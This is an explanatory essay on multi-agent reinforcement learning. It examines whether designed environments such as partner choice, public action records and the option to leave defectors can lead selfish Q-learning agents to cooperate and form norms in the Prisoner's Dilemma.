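# Norms among selfish learning agents: whether designed environments can replace a shared cooperative reward

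## Selfish learning agents and the absence of a shared reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of computer science that studies programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error while other agents around them are learning too. Each agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward later. A laboratory that builds all the agents can reward each of them for the group's success, but this is no longer possible once the agents have different owners. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars from competing companies. Each company wants its own passengers to arrive quickly, and the resulting congestion slows everyone.

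Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) proposed in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* that, even if nobody can give all the agents a cooperative reward, somebody may still be able to arrange the environment so that agents pursuing only their own reward learn to treat each other tolerably well. Their example was partner choice, a rule that lets agents pick whom they deal with. To judge the proposal, we first need to know what selfish learners do without such an arrangement.

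### The Prisoner's Dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, though all would be better off if all cooperated. The standard two-player case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect. With the numbers that Anastassacos and colleagues used, a player's own payoff is:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
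|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns a player 4 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever the partner does. The same is true for the partner, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

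These payoffs are usually written as T for exploiting a cooperator (4), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for being exploited (0). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. A further condition, 2R > T + S, means that a pair does better by cooperating steadily than by taking turns to exploit each other. Both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S) push players towards defection. Other dilemmas contain only one of these motives, such as greed in the game of chicken and fear in the stag hunt (Puelma Touzel, 2026, *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*).

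Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players, but only if they do not know which round is the last. (If they know, they defect in the last round, which leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, so they defect there too, and so on back to the start.) Suppose a payoff one round from now is worth γ times the same payoff today, and the partner plays Tit-for-Tat, cooperating at first and then copying the player's last action. Always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − γ). Always defecting yields 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total value of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is worth more whenever γ is above one third, and the same threshold applies against alternating between the two actions. Patient selfish players can therefore sustain cooperation. But two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, and the game itself does not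 determine which of the two outcomes learners will reach. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes the cooperative equilibria of the repeated game as notoriously hard to reach for agents that maximise only their own reward.

### Learning while the partner learns

Anastassacos and colleagues trained their agents with Q-learning. The agent stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the payoff it will collect now and in future if it takes action a in situation s. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate. With a small probability ε it acts at random, so that it goes on trying alternatives. After each action it corrects the estimate:

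Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the payoff just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ has the same role as before, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate.

Suppose an agent's partner cooperated last time, and the agent estimates the value of defecting in that situation at 10. It defects, the partner cooperates again, and it receives a reward of 4. Its highest estimate for any action in the new situation is 8. With a learning rate of α = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the target for the update is 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 11.2. This is 1.2 above the old estimate, so the agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, to 10.12.

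Now suppose the partner also learns and begins to answer defection with defection. When our agent next defects in the same situation, it receives 1. If its best later estimate is still 8, the evidence comes to 8.2 and the estimate drops to about 9.93. Only the partner's strategy differs between the two steps, since the rules and everything the agent can observe before it acts are the same.

Q-learning finds the best policy for a single learner in a fixed environment, given enough exploration, but this guarantee no longer holds with two learners. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) treats each player as facing, at any given moment, a fixed problem made up of the game and the opponent's current strategy. That problem nearly always has a single best answer, but the opponent's strategy changes with every update, and the best answer changes with it. Anastassacos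 and colleagues raise a second difficulty, credit assignment. Defecting harms an agent partly through what its partner learns from it, and this harm may appear many rounds later, when it is hard to trace to the defection. As a modest remedy for the opponent's changing strategy, they emptied each agent's memory after every episode so that it trained only on recent experience.

Anastassacos and colleagues report that two Q-learners in the repeated game, with no choice of partner, both learned to defect every time. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) cites several studies in which various learning agents tended to end up the same way. But in that paper's own model, where a population of selfish learners adjusts its strategies by gradient ascent (small steps in whichever direction raises each learner's payoff), differences in learning rate between individuals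 could decide whether the population ended in unconditional defection or in stable and nearly optimal cooperation. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) finds that independent Q-learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma need not settle at any equilibrium. They may fall into oscillations that appear only after millions of steps, and the arbitrary initial values of their estimates affect the path they take. Some simulated pairs appeared to settle into mutual cooperation for a whole run of 100,000 steps, in a phase that the paper classes as metastable (long-lived but not permanent).

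Cooperation among selfish learners is not enough to show that a designed environment worked, since the same learners might have cooperated without it. A test therefore has to compare runs with and without the design. Short runs can also make the design look more or less effective than it is.

### Changing what the agents are rewarded for

The more common remedy has been to change the reward, and Anastassacos and colleagues describe two examples. Hughes and colleagues (2018) trained agents to balance the game's payoff against a built-in preference for equal outcomes, known as inequity aversion. Jaques and colleagues (2019) gave agents extra reward for social influence, meaning actions that measurably changed what other agents did.

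A simplified version of inequity aversion shows how such methods work. It subtracts from each player's payoff a fraction k of the gap between the two players' payoffs. Exploiting a cooperator then yields 4 − 4k, which is less than the 3 from cooperating once k is above one quarter. This removes the greed but not the fear, because cooperating with a defector now yields −4k, which is worse than the original 0. The Prisoner's Dilemma has become a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria and the learners have to reach the better one.

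Adding the fairness term is real progress when there is one owner, but with many owners the first problem is incentives. An owner who leaves the term out gets 4 instead of 3 from every partner that keeps cooperating, at least until those partners learn to stop. Each owner therefore has much the same reason to drop the term as a player has to defect, so the dilemma that the new reward removed from the game now arises when owners choose a reward.

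To penalise a gap between payoffs, an agent must know the other agents' payoffs. Vinitsky and colleagues observe that most fully decentralised methods that reliably find good outcomes in these problems need public rewards or a way to redistribute rewards, and they put inequity aversion in this group. The social-influence method needs access to the other agents' policies, the rules by which they choose their actions. An agent's owner has reasons to keep its rewards and policies private. A reward function may be a trade secret or built from users' private data. A company will also want to revise its own agent's reward without disrupting everyone else's systems. People, such as human drivers sharing a road with automated ones, cannot broadcast their moment-to-moment rewards, though they can signal to others by honking.

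Separate owners could still give their agents a shared cooperative reward if a regulator required it or the owners agreed to it by contract. But somebody would have to inspect the inside of every agent to know whether its owner had complied.

### The argument for designing the environment

Anastassacos and colleagues make their case in a few sentences of an introduction and leave some steps implicit. The version below includes those steps.

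1. An agent trained in the ordinary way maximises its own reward.
2. In a decentralised setting it may not be possible to impose a cooperative reward on all the agents.
3. Left to themselves in a social dilemma, agents of this kind tend to learn behaviour that harms the others.
4. What an agent learns depends on its environment as well as on its reward, and somebody can shape the environment.
5. Therefore whoever shapes it should do so in such a way that even selfish agents learn behaviours that "do not severely hinder other agents" and, preferably, benefit society as a whole.

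They also suggest studying the social dynamics that produce norm-inducing behaviour, by which they mean behaviour that pushes other agents to adopt the strategy most agents already follow. An agent that retaliates against defectors is an example, because it makes defecting less rewarding for every agent it meets.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third often holds, but the work on learning rates shows that it depends on who is learning and how. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise.

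The argument assumes a designer who controls the place where the agents meet. Such control is fairly common, even where no single party controls the agents themselves, which is the source of the original problem. The operator of an online marketplace decides which traders see each other's records, and a road authority puts up traffic lights. Neither needs to inspect or change anyone's software. The assumption fails where agents share no common platform, where they can leave for one with laxer rules, or where the operator has interests of its own. The argument does not cover how the designer gets its authority or why it would use that authority well.

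A designer with such power could also fine defection directly instead of relying on norms. A fine of 2 for every defection would cut the defector's payoffs from 4 to 2 and from 1 to −1, so cooperation would dominate. This is also environment design, because it leaves the agents' goals unchanged. It requires an authority that observes every encounter, judges it correctly and collects the fine. That may be feasible in a game with two labelled actions, but much less so where cooperation means something like leaving a fair share of a resource for others. Partner choice requires less of the designer, who only has to publish a record and let the agents act on it.

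The conclusion contains two claims that need separate evidence. The weak claim is that selfish agents can learn not to hinder others severely, and the strong claim is that what they learn can benefit society. Anastassacos and colleagues define neither "severely" nor "beneficial". If benefit is measured by total payoff, a society can meet the strong standard without meeting the weak one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that defect on each other earn 2 between them. If one starts to cooperate while the other keeps defecting, their total rises to 4, but the exploited cooperator's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Agents can also meet the weak standard without the strong one if they learn simply to keep out of each other's way, which hinders nobody but produces none of the gains of cooperation. Testing the weak claim therefore requires each agent's payoff, not just the average reward that experiments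 most often report.

### Three accounts of a norm

Anastassacos and colleagues hope for behaviour that works like a social norm. The word "norm" has several meanings in this literature, but in all of them a norm is more than a regularity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives brushing one's teeth in the morning as an example of a mere regularity, because nearly everyone does it but nobody does it because others do.

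Vinitsky and colleagues define norms as collective patterns of approval and disapproval, or sanctions. Their simulations add to each agent's reward an incentive to punish in line with the group. The researchers take a norm to have formed when the group has settled into a stable pattern of behaviour and agents that deviate from it are punished more than agents that conform. Whether an act counts as a transgression depends entirely on whether the group has punished similar acts before. But all the agents must know which events count as punishment.

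A different tradition starts from classification. *Normative Modules* (2024) summarises a model by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, in which an institution classifies all behaviour as punishable or not punishable, everyone knows the classification, and some enforcement mechanism makes behaviour that is not punishable more attractive. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adopts a similar definition for a test of AI agents. It defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, upheld by observable sanctions rather than by physical constraints or the agent's own task. An agent in its simulated world can always carry out the forbidden move but is penalised afterwards. An environment designer who makes defection impossible has therefore imposed a physical constraint, not a norm. The classification account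 also covers acts that nobody has yet committed, because an institution can rule on new cases that no past punishment addresses.

The third account relies on expectations and not on punishment. Morsky and Akçay (2019), in *Evolution of social norms and correlated equilibria*, model a norm as a prescription for one's own behaviour combined with a description of how others will behave. Both depend on outside events that have no meaning in themselves. Puelma Touzel restates the theory for learning agents and illustrates it with a game of chicken in which two cars approach a crossing. If both stop, each gets 3. If only one stops, it gets 1 and the other gets 3.5. If both go, they crash and each gets 0.

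Two drivers who always stopped would get 3 each, but either could then gain by going. Without any signal, the only Nash equilibrium in which both drivers follow the same rule is for each to stop at random two times in three. Each then averages 2.33, and they crash in one meeting out of nine. A pair of lights could instead show stop to both drivers, or stop to one and go to the other, with each of these three combinations equally likely. Each driver sees only their own light. A driver who sees go knows that the other has been told to stop, so going brings 3.5 and stopping brings 3. A driver who sees stop knows that the other is equally likely to have either signal, so stopping is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and going is worth (3.5 + 0)/2 = 1.75. Both drivers therefore do best by obeying, as long as each expects the other to obey. They average 2.5 and never crash.

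This is a correlated equilibrium, in which each player receives a signal recommending an action and nobody gains by ignoring theirs if the others follow. Gintis (2010), in *Social norms as choreography*, compares the source of the signals to a choreographer. The result is an equilibrium of a larger game, which a person or an accident of culture has created by adding signals to the original. Gintis stresses that it is not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which had no lights.

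The method has a limit that is directly relevant to the proposal of Anastassacos and colleagues. Signals work by changing what a player expects the other to do. This is enough in chicken, where the best action depends on what the other player does, but no signal can make cooperation worthwhile in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always the best action. There the environment has to change the consequences of defecting, through later encounters or sanctions. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning* makes the same distinction between norms that transform the payoffs and norms that select among existing equilibria, but notes that many models combine them.

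### A test for learned behaviour

From these accounts one can put together a test for deciding whether a group of agents has learned a norm or only a habit. It has four conditions:

- Most of the agents follow the pattern, and they keep to it over time.
- The rules of the environment leave them free to do otherwise.
- They follow it because of what the others do, so that the same agents would learn something else in a group with a different pattern.
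- An agent that breaks the pattern meets a response from other agents that lowers its payoff, and that they would not have made had it complied.

Universal defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma shows why the last two conditions are needed. The pattern is stable, any agent is free to cooperate, and one that does gets 0 instead of 1. But its partner was going to defect anyway, so the loss is not a response to the agent's cooperation, and in a single game defecting is best whatever the others do. Universal defection is therefore a habit rather than a norm. Tit-for-Tat is a better candidate for a norm because the partner's defection is a response to the player's own.

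Traffic lights are a harder case. A driver who runs a red light may crash, but the other driver was going anyway, so the crash is not a sanction. Under the test, obeying the lights is a convention until somebody honks at the offender or fines them, whereas for Puelma Touzel it is already a norm. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) draws the same boundary as the test. Following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, it distinguishes norms from conventions, which lack the expectation of sanctions, and from moral rules, which bind people whatever others do.

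The test is more lenient than Bicchieri's account in one respect. On her account, people comply with a norm partly because they believe others think they ought to. A Q-learner estimates payoffs but has nothing that corresponds to a belief about what others think is right, so by her standard a society of Q-learners has no norms. The third condition replaces that belief with something an experimenter can check by moving agents between groups and letting them keep learning.

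The test also does not assess whether the norm is good. Darius and colleagues warn that norms that emerge among artificial agents without oversight may be inefficient, unstable or unjust, and may exclude agents that do not conform. A group could meet all four conditions and still satisfy neither the weak claim nor the strong one.

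## Choosing partners from a public record of behaviour

The main evidence for Anastassacos and colleagues' proposal is the experiment they published in April 2020. They put 20 learning agents in one population, rewarded each only with its own payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma described above, and let the agents choose whom to play with. They ran the simulation 14 times and compared it with a control that paired agents at random.

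### Choosing a partner, then playing

In each round, every agent sees the last action of each of the 19 others and picks one as its partner, which cannot refuse. Each pair then plays a single game, in which each player sees the other's last action before choosing its own. An agent plays the game it started plus one for every agent that picked it, so it plays one game if nobody picks it and six if five others do. Each agent is picked once on average, so the average agent plays two games a round.

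Each agent has two neural networks: a choosing network that estimates the value of each possible partner, and a playing network that estimates the values of cooperating and defecting. Leung, Turrini and colleagues point out in *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* that both players update their playing networks after a game, but only the agent that chose its partner updates its choosing network. Without exploration, a population that had learned to defect would never again produce a partner with a record of cooperation.

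Since the playing network's only input is whether the partner last cooperated or defected, it can learn just four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, Tit-for-Tat, and the reverse of Tit-for-Tat (cooperating with defectors and defecting against cooperators). Unlike in a game between two fixed players, the action that Tit-for-Tat copies may be one the partner took towards another agent, so an agent can retaliate on behalf of a third party it has never met.

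The designer controls the payoffs, the public record and whether agents can choose their partners. The agents have to learn for themselves that a record of cooperation is good and that they should avoid defectors.

### Four phases of learning

When agents were matched at random, mutual defection prevailed. When they could choose partners, they also began by defecting, but after about 15,000 episodes (batches of rounds) most were cooperating, passing through four phases on the way. Leung and colleagues found a similar sequence with the same payoffs and selection rule, in a population of 30 agents that saw only some of each other's games. They also counted how many agents followed each strategy, which helps show what drove the change. The episode numbers below are theirs, averaged over 20 simulations.

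In the first 1,000 episodes the four strategies were about equally common, and the most frequent outcome was that one player exploited the other. A rough calculation shows why agents learn to choose good partners before they learn to play well. An agent's record is clean if it cooperated in its last action and marked if it defected. If the four strategies are equally common and pairs are random, half of all records are clean. All the unconditional cooperators have clean records, none of the unconditional defectors do, and the other two groups are evenly split. Whatever the chooser's own record, a partner with a clean record cooperates three times in four, and a partner with a marked record one time in four. Picking a partner with a clean record therefore adds 1.5 to the chooser's expected payoff in that game, even if the chooser intends to defect.

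Between episodes 1,000 and 12,500, when the agents had learned to choose partners, mutual defection became much rarer and exploitation was about as common as mutual cooperation. Cooperators and defectors were both choosing cooperators. Unconditional cooperators bore most of the harm in the experiment, and their number fell slightly during this period. A cooperator gets 0 from every exploiter that picks it, and since it cannot refuse, its only defence is to start defecting.

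From about episode 12,500 to 17,000, the number of agents playing Tit-for-Tat rose and mutual cooperation grew sharply. Defectors could still pick partners with clean records, but more and more of those partners retaliated. After episode 17,000, over 90% of games ended in mutual cooperation. Tit-for-Tat was the most common strategy by then, followed by unconditional cooperation.

The sequence varies somewhat with the set-up. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) followed 32 agents over 200,000 rounds and compared their results with those of 2020. When agents could see a partner's last five or ten actions, mutual cooperation rose first, then gave way to exploitation and then to mutual defection before it recovered. In these runs too, cooperation lasted only once enough agents retaliated.

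### What one defection costs

For simplicity, we can assume that all the other agents in the mature population play Tit-for-Tat and pick only partners with clean records, and that records change between rounds. An average agent plays one game it started and one started by another agent. If it cooperates, it earns 3 from each.

| Round | Always cooperates | Defects in round 1 only | Always defects |
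|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

An agent that defects gains 1 per game, or 2 in the round. In the next round nobody picks it, so it loses an incoming game worth 3. It can still pick a partner, but that partner sees its marked record and defects. If the agent cooperates in that game to clear its record, it gets 0 instead of 3. Defecting therefore gains it 2 in the present round and loses it 6 in the next, so an agent that values the next round at more than a third of the present one does better to cooperate.

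Losing incoming games is enough on its own to deter a persistent defector. If everyone avoided agents with marked records but nobody retaliated, the defector would earn 4 a round from the one game it started, while a cooperator would earn 6. Under random matching, the defector would still play two games a round and earn 8. More than a third of its partners, or at least 7 of the other 19 agents, would then have to retaliate before cooperation earned more.

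Early in the run, neither penalty exists. Agents that have not yet learned to choose pick partners more or less at random, so an agent with a marked record is picked about as often as any other. When the four strategies are equally common, half of all partners cooperate with an agent whatever its record. The unconditional cooperators always do, and they are joined by the Tit-for-Tat players if the record is clean or by the reverse players if it is marked. Cooperating then earns 1.5 per game on average and defecting earns 2.5, so a selfish learner that starts to defect at this stage is responding correctly to the population it is in.

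A clean record becomes valuable as soon as agents choose their partners, yet Leung and colleagues' population took more than 11,000 further episodes to turn towards cooperation. One likely reason is that missed games are hard to learn from. The playing network updates its estimates after games, so it has nothing to update from when an agent isn't invited to play. Retaliation, however, lowers the agent's payoff in a game it has played. This would explain why cooperation spread only when Tit-for-Tat did, although the loss of partners alone would have made persistent defection unprofitable.

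### Cooperative equilibria that learners miss

Universal cooperation is an equilibrium both with partner choice and in the control, where matching is random. Suppose that in the control all agents play Tit-for-Tat and everyone's record is clean. An agent that defects in both its games gains 2, then meets two partners who retaliate, and loses 6 if it cooperates to clear its record. Nobody gains by defecting. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, prove a stronger result for randomly matched players who each see a few of their partner's past actions. They construct strategies that sustain cooperation in various environments even when a small part of the population is committed to a fixed way of playing.

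Universal defection is also an equilibrium under both rules, because when every partner defects, an agent has no reason to prefer one over another. But partner choice does change the path learners take from a mixed starting point, because it gives them a reason to care about records while few agents retaliate.

Other experiments confirm that a visible record is not enough to make learners cooperate. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) removed partner choice from a population whose agents could still take account of reputations and past interactions, and all the agents ended up defecting.

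Son and colleagues show that the result of random matching also depends on how many partners each agent can meet. They matched agents at random with their neighbours on a range of networks. On most of the densely connected networks, almost every game ended in mutual defection. Cooperation did better on sparse networks and on those where a strategy had to pass through many agents to reach the whole population. They argue that an agent with few neighbours meets the same strategies repeatedly, so it has time to learn that cooperating with retaliators is worthwhile. They attribute part of the effect of partner choice to the same cause, since agents that choose their partners end up playing a narrower range of opponents. If they are right, a designer could get some of the benefit of partner choice by keeping groups small.

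### Who pays for retaliation

Anastassacos and colleagues count Tit-for-Tat as norm-inducing behaviour. A defector that meets enough retaliators learns to cooperate, and if it does so by playing Tit-for-Tat, it adds to the pressure on the remaining defectors to cooperate. If it becomes an unconditional cooperator instead, it doesn't retaliate, and the remaining defectors can exploit it.

Retaliators nevertheless earn less than unconditional cooperators, who had the highest payoffs in the 2020 experiment. Suppose agent A has defected and now cooperates with agent B to clear its record. B plays Tit-for-Tat, so it defects and receives 4. An unconditional cooperator would have received 3 and kept its good standing. The public record now shows that B defected but not that it was punishing A, so in the next round nobody picks B, and the partner that B picks retaliates. B has gained 1 and stands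 to lose 6.

The agent that retaliated against B now has a defection on its own record, so the next Tit-for-Tat player it picks will defect against it. One defection can spread from agent to agent in this way until it reaches an unconditional cooperator, which does not retaliate.

Economists know this weakness from the study of image scoring, a rule under which every cooperative act improves a reputation and every defection damages it, whatever the reason. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information*, analyse a large population of randomly matched players whose records show only their own past actions. They prove that no strict equilibrium (one in which every player would lose by switching) can support cooperation when payoffs are submodular, which roughly means that defecting gains at least as much against a cooperator as against a defector.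 In the game that Anastassacos and colleagues used, both gains are exactly 1, and defecting damages an agent's record equally in both cases. An agent that finds it worthwhile to cooperate with cooperators should therefore find it equally worthwhile to cooperate with defectors, and has no strict incentive to play Tit-for-Tat.

In theory, the remedy is a more informative record. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2021) shows in a later model that records can support a wider range of behaviour if they can depend on what both players in a match did. If a designer published the partner's action next to the agent's own, others could tell punishment from exploitation.

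An unconditional cooperator in this population is a second-order free rider, an agent that cooperates but leaves others to punish defectors and bear the losses from doing so. Partner choice reduces the problem in one respect, because a chooser loses nothing by avoiding a defector and usually benefits. But it also makes the problem worse, because choosers reward the agents that never punish.

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested whether reputation could compensate agents for punishing defectors. In populations of five, agents could punish as a separate action after each game, with a penalty for both sides. Agents chose partners by reputation, and punishing a defector raised the punisher's reputation by two points, twice as much as cooperating did. In one version, agents lost a net 3 units of reward when they punished a defector. No population learned to punish, and all ended in defection. In the other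 version, punishers gained a net 2 units, and all populations converged to cooperation.

This looks at odds with the 2020 result, where agents did learn to retaliate without any special reward. The timing of the losses probably explains much of the difference. Retaliating in the 2020 design means defecting, which earns 1 more than cooperating in the same game and lowers the agent's standing only afterwards. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's first version, the agent lost reward at once and any benefit to its reputation came later. Trial-and-error learners pick up the immediate effect far more easily. Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations were also much smaller, and each pair played ten rounds together, so the comparison is not exact.

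### Whether the agents learned a norm

The mature population meets the first two conditions of the test described earlier. Most agents cooperate with cooperators and keep doing so, and the rules allow every agent to defect in every game.

The third condition is that agents follow the pattern because of what others do. The four phases are better evidence of this than the random-matching control, which is inconclusive because it changes the rules as well as the group's behaviour. The rules and payoffs stay fixed throughout a run, yet defecting is the better strategy at the start and cooperating is better later, when others have learned to choose partners and retaliate.

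Others also stop picking a defector, and its next partner is likely to defect against it. Cooperating would have avoided both responses, and both lower its payoff, so the fourth condition holds. The population has learned a norm in this sense, though an odd one, because the agents enforce a stricter rule than most of them follow. Most agents defect against those who have defected, but the population penalises every defection alike, including the ones that uphold the norm.

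The norm might also weaken with success. In a population without real defectors, a marked record shows only an accident or a past retaliation. Its owner will probably cooperate next time, so choosers have little reason to avoid it. Unconditional cooperators also earn more than retaliators, so learning may make retaliators less common. A population with few retaliators and little avoidance of marked records would be easy to exploit. This did not happen in Leung and colleagues' main simulations, where Tit-for-Tat remained the most common strategy to the end.

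### The earlier version with a built-in norm

In an earlier version of the work, *Understanding The Impact of Partner Choice on Cooperation and Social Norms* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019), agents with nothing added to their payoffs quickly learned to defect, whether or not they could choose their partners. The simulation had 50 agents, which could see one another's last ten interactions. They adjusted the probabilities of their actions directly and received 5 for exploiting a cooperator, whereas the later version used Q-learning and a reward of 4.

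The researchers then added a norm to the reward. An agent that defected lost 1/35 of a point for every agent that had complied with the norm in that episode. With this penalty and partner choice, all the agents learned to cooperate within 5,000 episodes. With the same penalty and random partners, they learned to defect, because too few agents cooperated early on for the penalty to matter.

The penalty alone was too small to remove the dilemma. If all 50 agents comply, it is about 1.43. Exploiting a cooperator then yields 3.57, more than the 3 from cooperating, but defecting against a defector yields −0.43, less than the 0 from cooperating. The penalty therefore removes fear as a reason to defect but leaves greed, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game of chicken. The rest of the incentive to cooperate had to come from partner choice.

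This version is a weaker case of environment design than its successor because it depends on a term in each agent's reward that counts how many others comply. The 2020 experiment produced cooperation without that term, but it also used a smaller temptation to defect, a smaller population, a shorter record and a different learning method. Longer training may also have mattered. The later population needed about three times as many episodes as the earlier runs lasted, although episodes are hard to compare across learning methods. It is unclear which of these changes made the built-in norm unnecessary.

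The earlier version also includes an experiment on conventions that the later one omits. Paired agents earned 5 each if they picked the same option, A or B, and nothing otherwise. Randomly matched agents all settled on the same option. Agents that could choose their partners split into two groups of similar size, one for each option, and by the end the groups hardly ever met. When the researchers lowered the reward for B to 4 or 3, the B group shrank but survived, which lowered the population's total payoff.

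When five agents that always played B were added, they eventually drew the whole population to B under random matching. With partner choice, the agents that preferred A avoided them. Partner choice can therefore protect an established pattern from a disruptive minority, but it can also protect a worse pattern from a better one. This matters less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defectors want to meet cooperators and not each other.

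### What the design depends on

A record of one action is a thin basis for judging an agent. Dasgupta and Musolesi object that an antisocial agent could cooperate occasionally to attract a cooperative partner and then exploit it, a possibility that the 2020 study did not explore. In a mature population, this strategy should do worse than steady cooperation. An agent that defects in one round and repairs its record in the next earns 8 and then 0, an average of 4, while a steady cooperator averages 6. Even if nobody retaliated, the defector would earn 8 and then 3, an average of 5.5.

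Longer records can delay cooperation. Son and colleagues compared records of one, five and ten actions and found that cooperation reached about the same level with all three, but took roughly twice as long with the longer records. A Tit-for-Tat player looks much like a defector if it has recently retaliated, but otherwise looks like an unconditional cooperator. An exploiter that sees only the last action therefore cannot tell which agents with clean records will retaliate. A longer record shows retaliators' past defections, so exploiters can select the agents that never retaliate.

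In the 2020 design, the choosing network could in effect tell the other agents apart, but the playing network could not. Son and colleagues gave both networks an identifying number for each agent. This reduced cooperation when the record held only one action, with fewer than 30% of games ending in mutual cooperation. With five or ten actions, more than 50% did, and the difference from the runs without identities was no longer statistically significant. They explain the drop by cooperators having more to learn than defectors. A defector that nobody picks has to learn only to defect against its chosen victim, whereas a popular cooperator has to learn separately to retaliate against each agent exploiting it. When agents cannot recognise individuals, what they learn from one defector applies to all.

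Leung and colleagues' agents normally explored in 1% of their decisions. At 0.5%, cooperation began to grow around episode 25,000 instead of 12,500. At 5%, it developed faster but stayed below 80%, and more agents became unconditional cooperators, which left the population less able to resist defectors. A possible reason is that accidental defections invite retaliation, and agents that retaliate lose standing. Half of all random moves in the game are defections, so 30 agents playing 30 games a round defect by accident about three times every ten rounds at the 1% rate and 15 times at the 5% rate. In a real system, accidents come from faults and misunderstandings, and a designer cannot simply set their frequency.

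Being picked never hurts an agent in the 2020 experiment, because no payoff is negative and an agent that nobody picks gets nothing from the missing game. The published work does not discuss this, but it affects incentives. The payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 are the same as if cooperating lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 3, and each player also received 1 for every game it played. When everyone plays a fixed number of games, the extra 1 does not affect incentives. With partner choice, the number of games depends on an agent's reputation, so the extra 1 rewards being picked, even by exploiters. Without it, a cooperator would lose 1 each time an exploiter picked it and would sometimes be better off with a bad record that kept others away.

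Son and colleagues' payoffs provide a partial check. Their agents lost 0.3 when exploited and 0.2 in mutual defection, so being picked by a defector was worse than being left alone. Mutual cooperation still became prevalent as long as the players could not identify one another. Rewarding popularity is therefore not essential in every design. But cooperating in their game gave the partner five times what the cooperator gave up, compared with three times in the 2020 study, which made cooperation easier to sustain. Subtracting 1 from each of the 2020 payoffs and changing nothing else would show how much of that study's result depends on rewarding popularity.

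## Leaving a partner who defects

Agents in the 2020 experiment could pick anyone as a partner, and nobody they picked could refuse. Few real settings offer that much choice. A firm can usually end its contract with a bad supplier, but it cannot force the best supplier to take over, so it has to choose from those available.

In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Leung and Turrini (2024) gave 20 agents only this weaker power to stay or leave. The reward was still 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, but it was 5 instead of 4 for exploiting a cooperator. The program forms the first pairs at random. In each of 20 rounds, every agent sees its partner's last action and decides whether to stay. If either leaves, both enter a pool, where the program pairs agents at random and sometimes reunites the same two. Every pair then plays one game.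 Agents in a new pair also see each other's last action, even though it was aimed at somebody else. The designer therefore still provides a record, but each agent sees only its current partner's.

An agent can learn any of four rules for keeping partners: always stay, always leave, Out-for-Tat (stay with a partner that cooperated and leave one that defected), and the reverse of Out-for-Tat. Earlier studies built Out-for-Tat into simulated agents and found that it sustained cooperation. Leung and Turrini's agents had no built-in rule and used Q-learning, with separate estimates for the choice to stay or leave and the choice to cooperate or defect.

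### Learning to leave before learning to retaliate

When the program re-paired everyone at random each round, the agents soon all defected. With the option to leave, they also learned to defect in the first 500 episodes, and most kept changing partners. By episode 3,000, many had learned either to stay with any partner or to follow Out-for-Tat. Large numbers of agents began to cooperate only after these two rules had become dominant. Some cooperated unconditionally, and others played Tit-for-Tat. By episode 100,000, nearly 80% were cooperating, and in runs twice as long the figure levelled off at around 85%. About a fifth of the agents were still changing partners each round. Agents that always defected made most of the decisions to leave.

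Leung and Turrini explain the order by how easy each rule is to learn. Staying with a cooperator benefits an agent no matter what it intends to do, and leaving a defector carries no penalty. The benefit of retaliating is harder to detect because it depends on what other agents learn from the retaliation.

Once agents leave defectors, a defector's reward depends on who is in the pool. If a share q of the agents there will cooperate with it, its expected reward per round is 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. This exceeds the 3 from steady cooperation only if q is above one half. Cooperators in settled pairs don't enter the pool, so defectors are more common there than in the population as a whole. The two learned rules, leaving defectors and Tit-for-Tat, support each other, because a defector that has been left meets new partners that see its last action and defect in return, which reduces q further.

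When the researchers imposed Out-for-Tat on everyone, mutual defection declined sooner, but the final level of cooperation was again a little over 80%. Having to discover the rule mainly slowed the population down. The researchers caution that the result may depend on how the agents explore. Their agents made fewer random choices as one action came to look better than the other, which helped cooperating pairs stay together, whereas a fixed rate of random choices would keep breaking them up.

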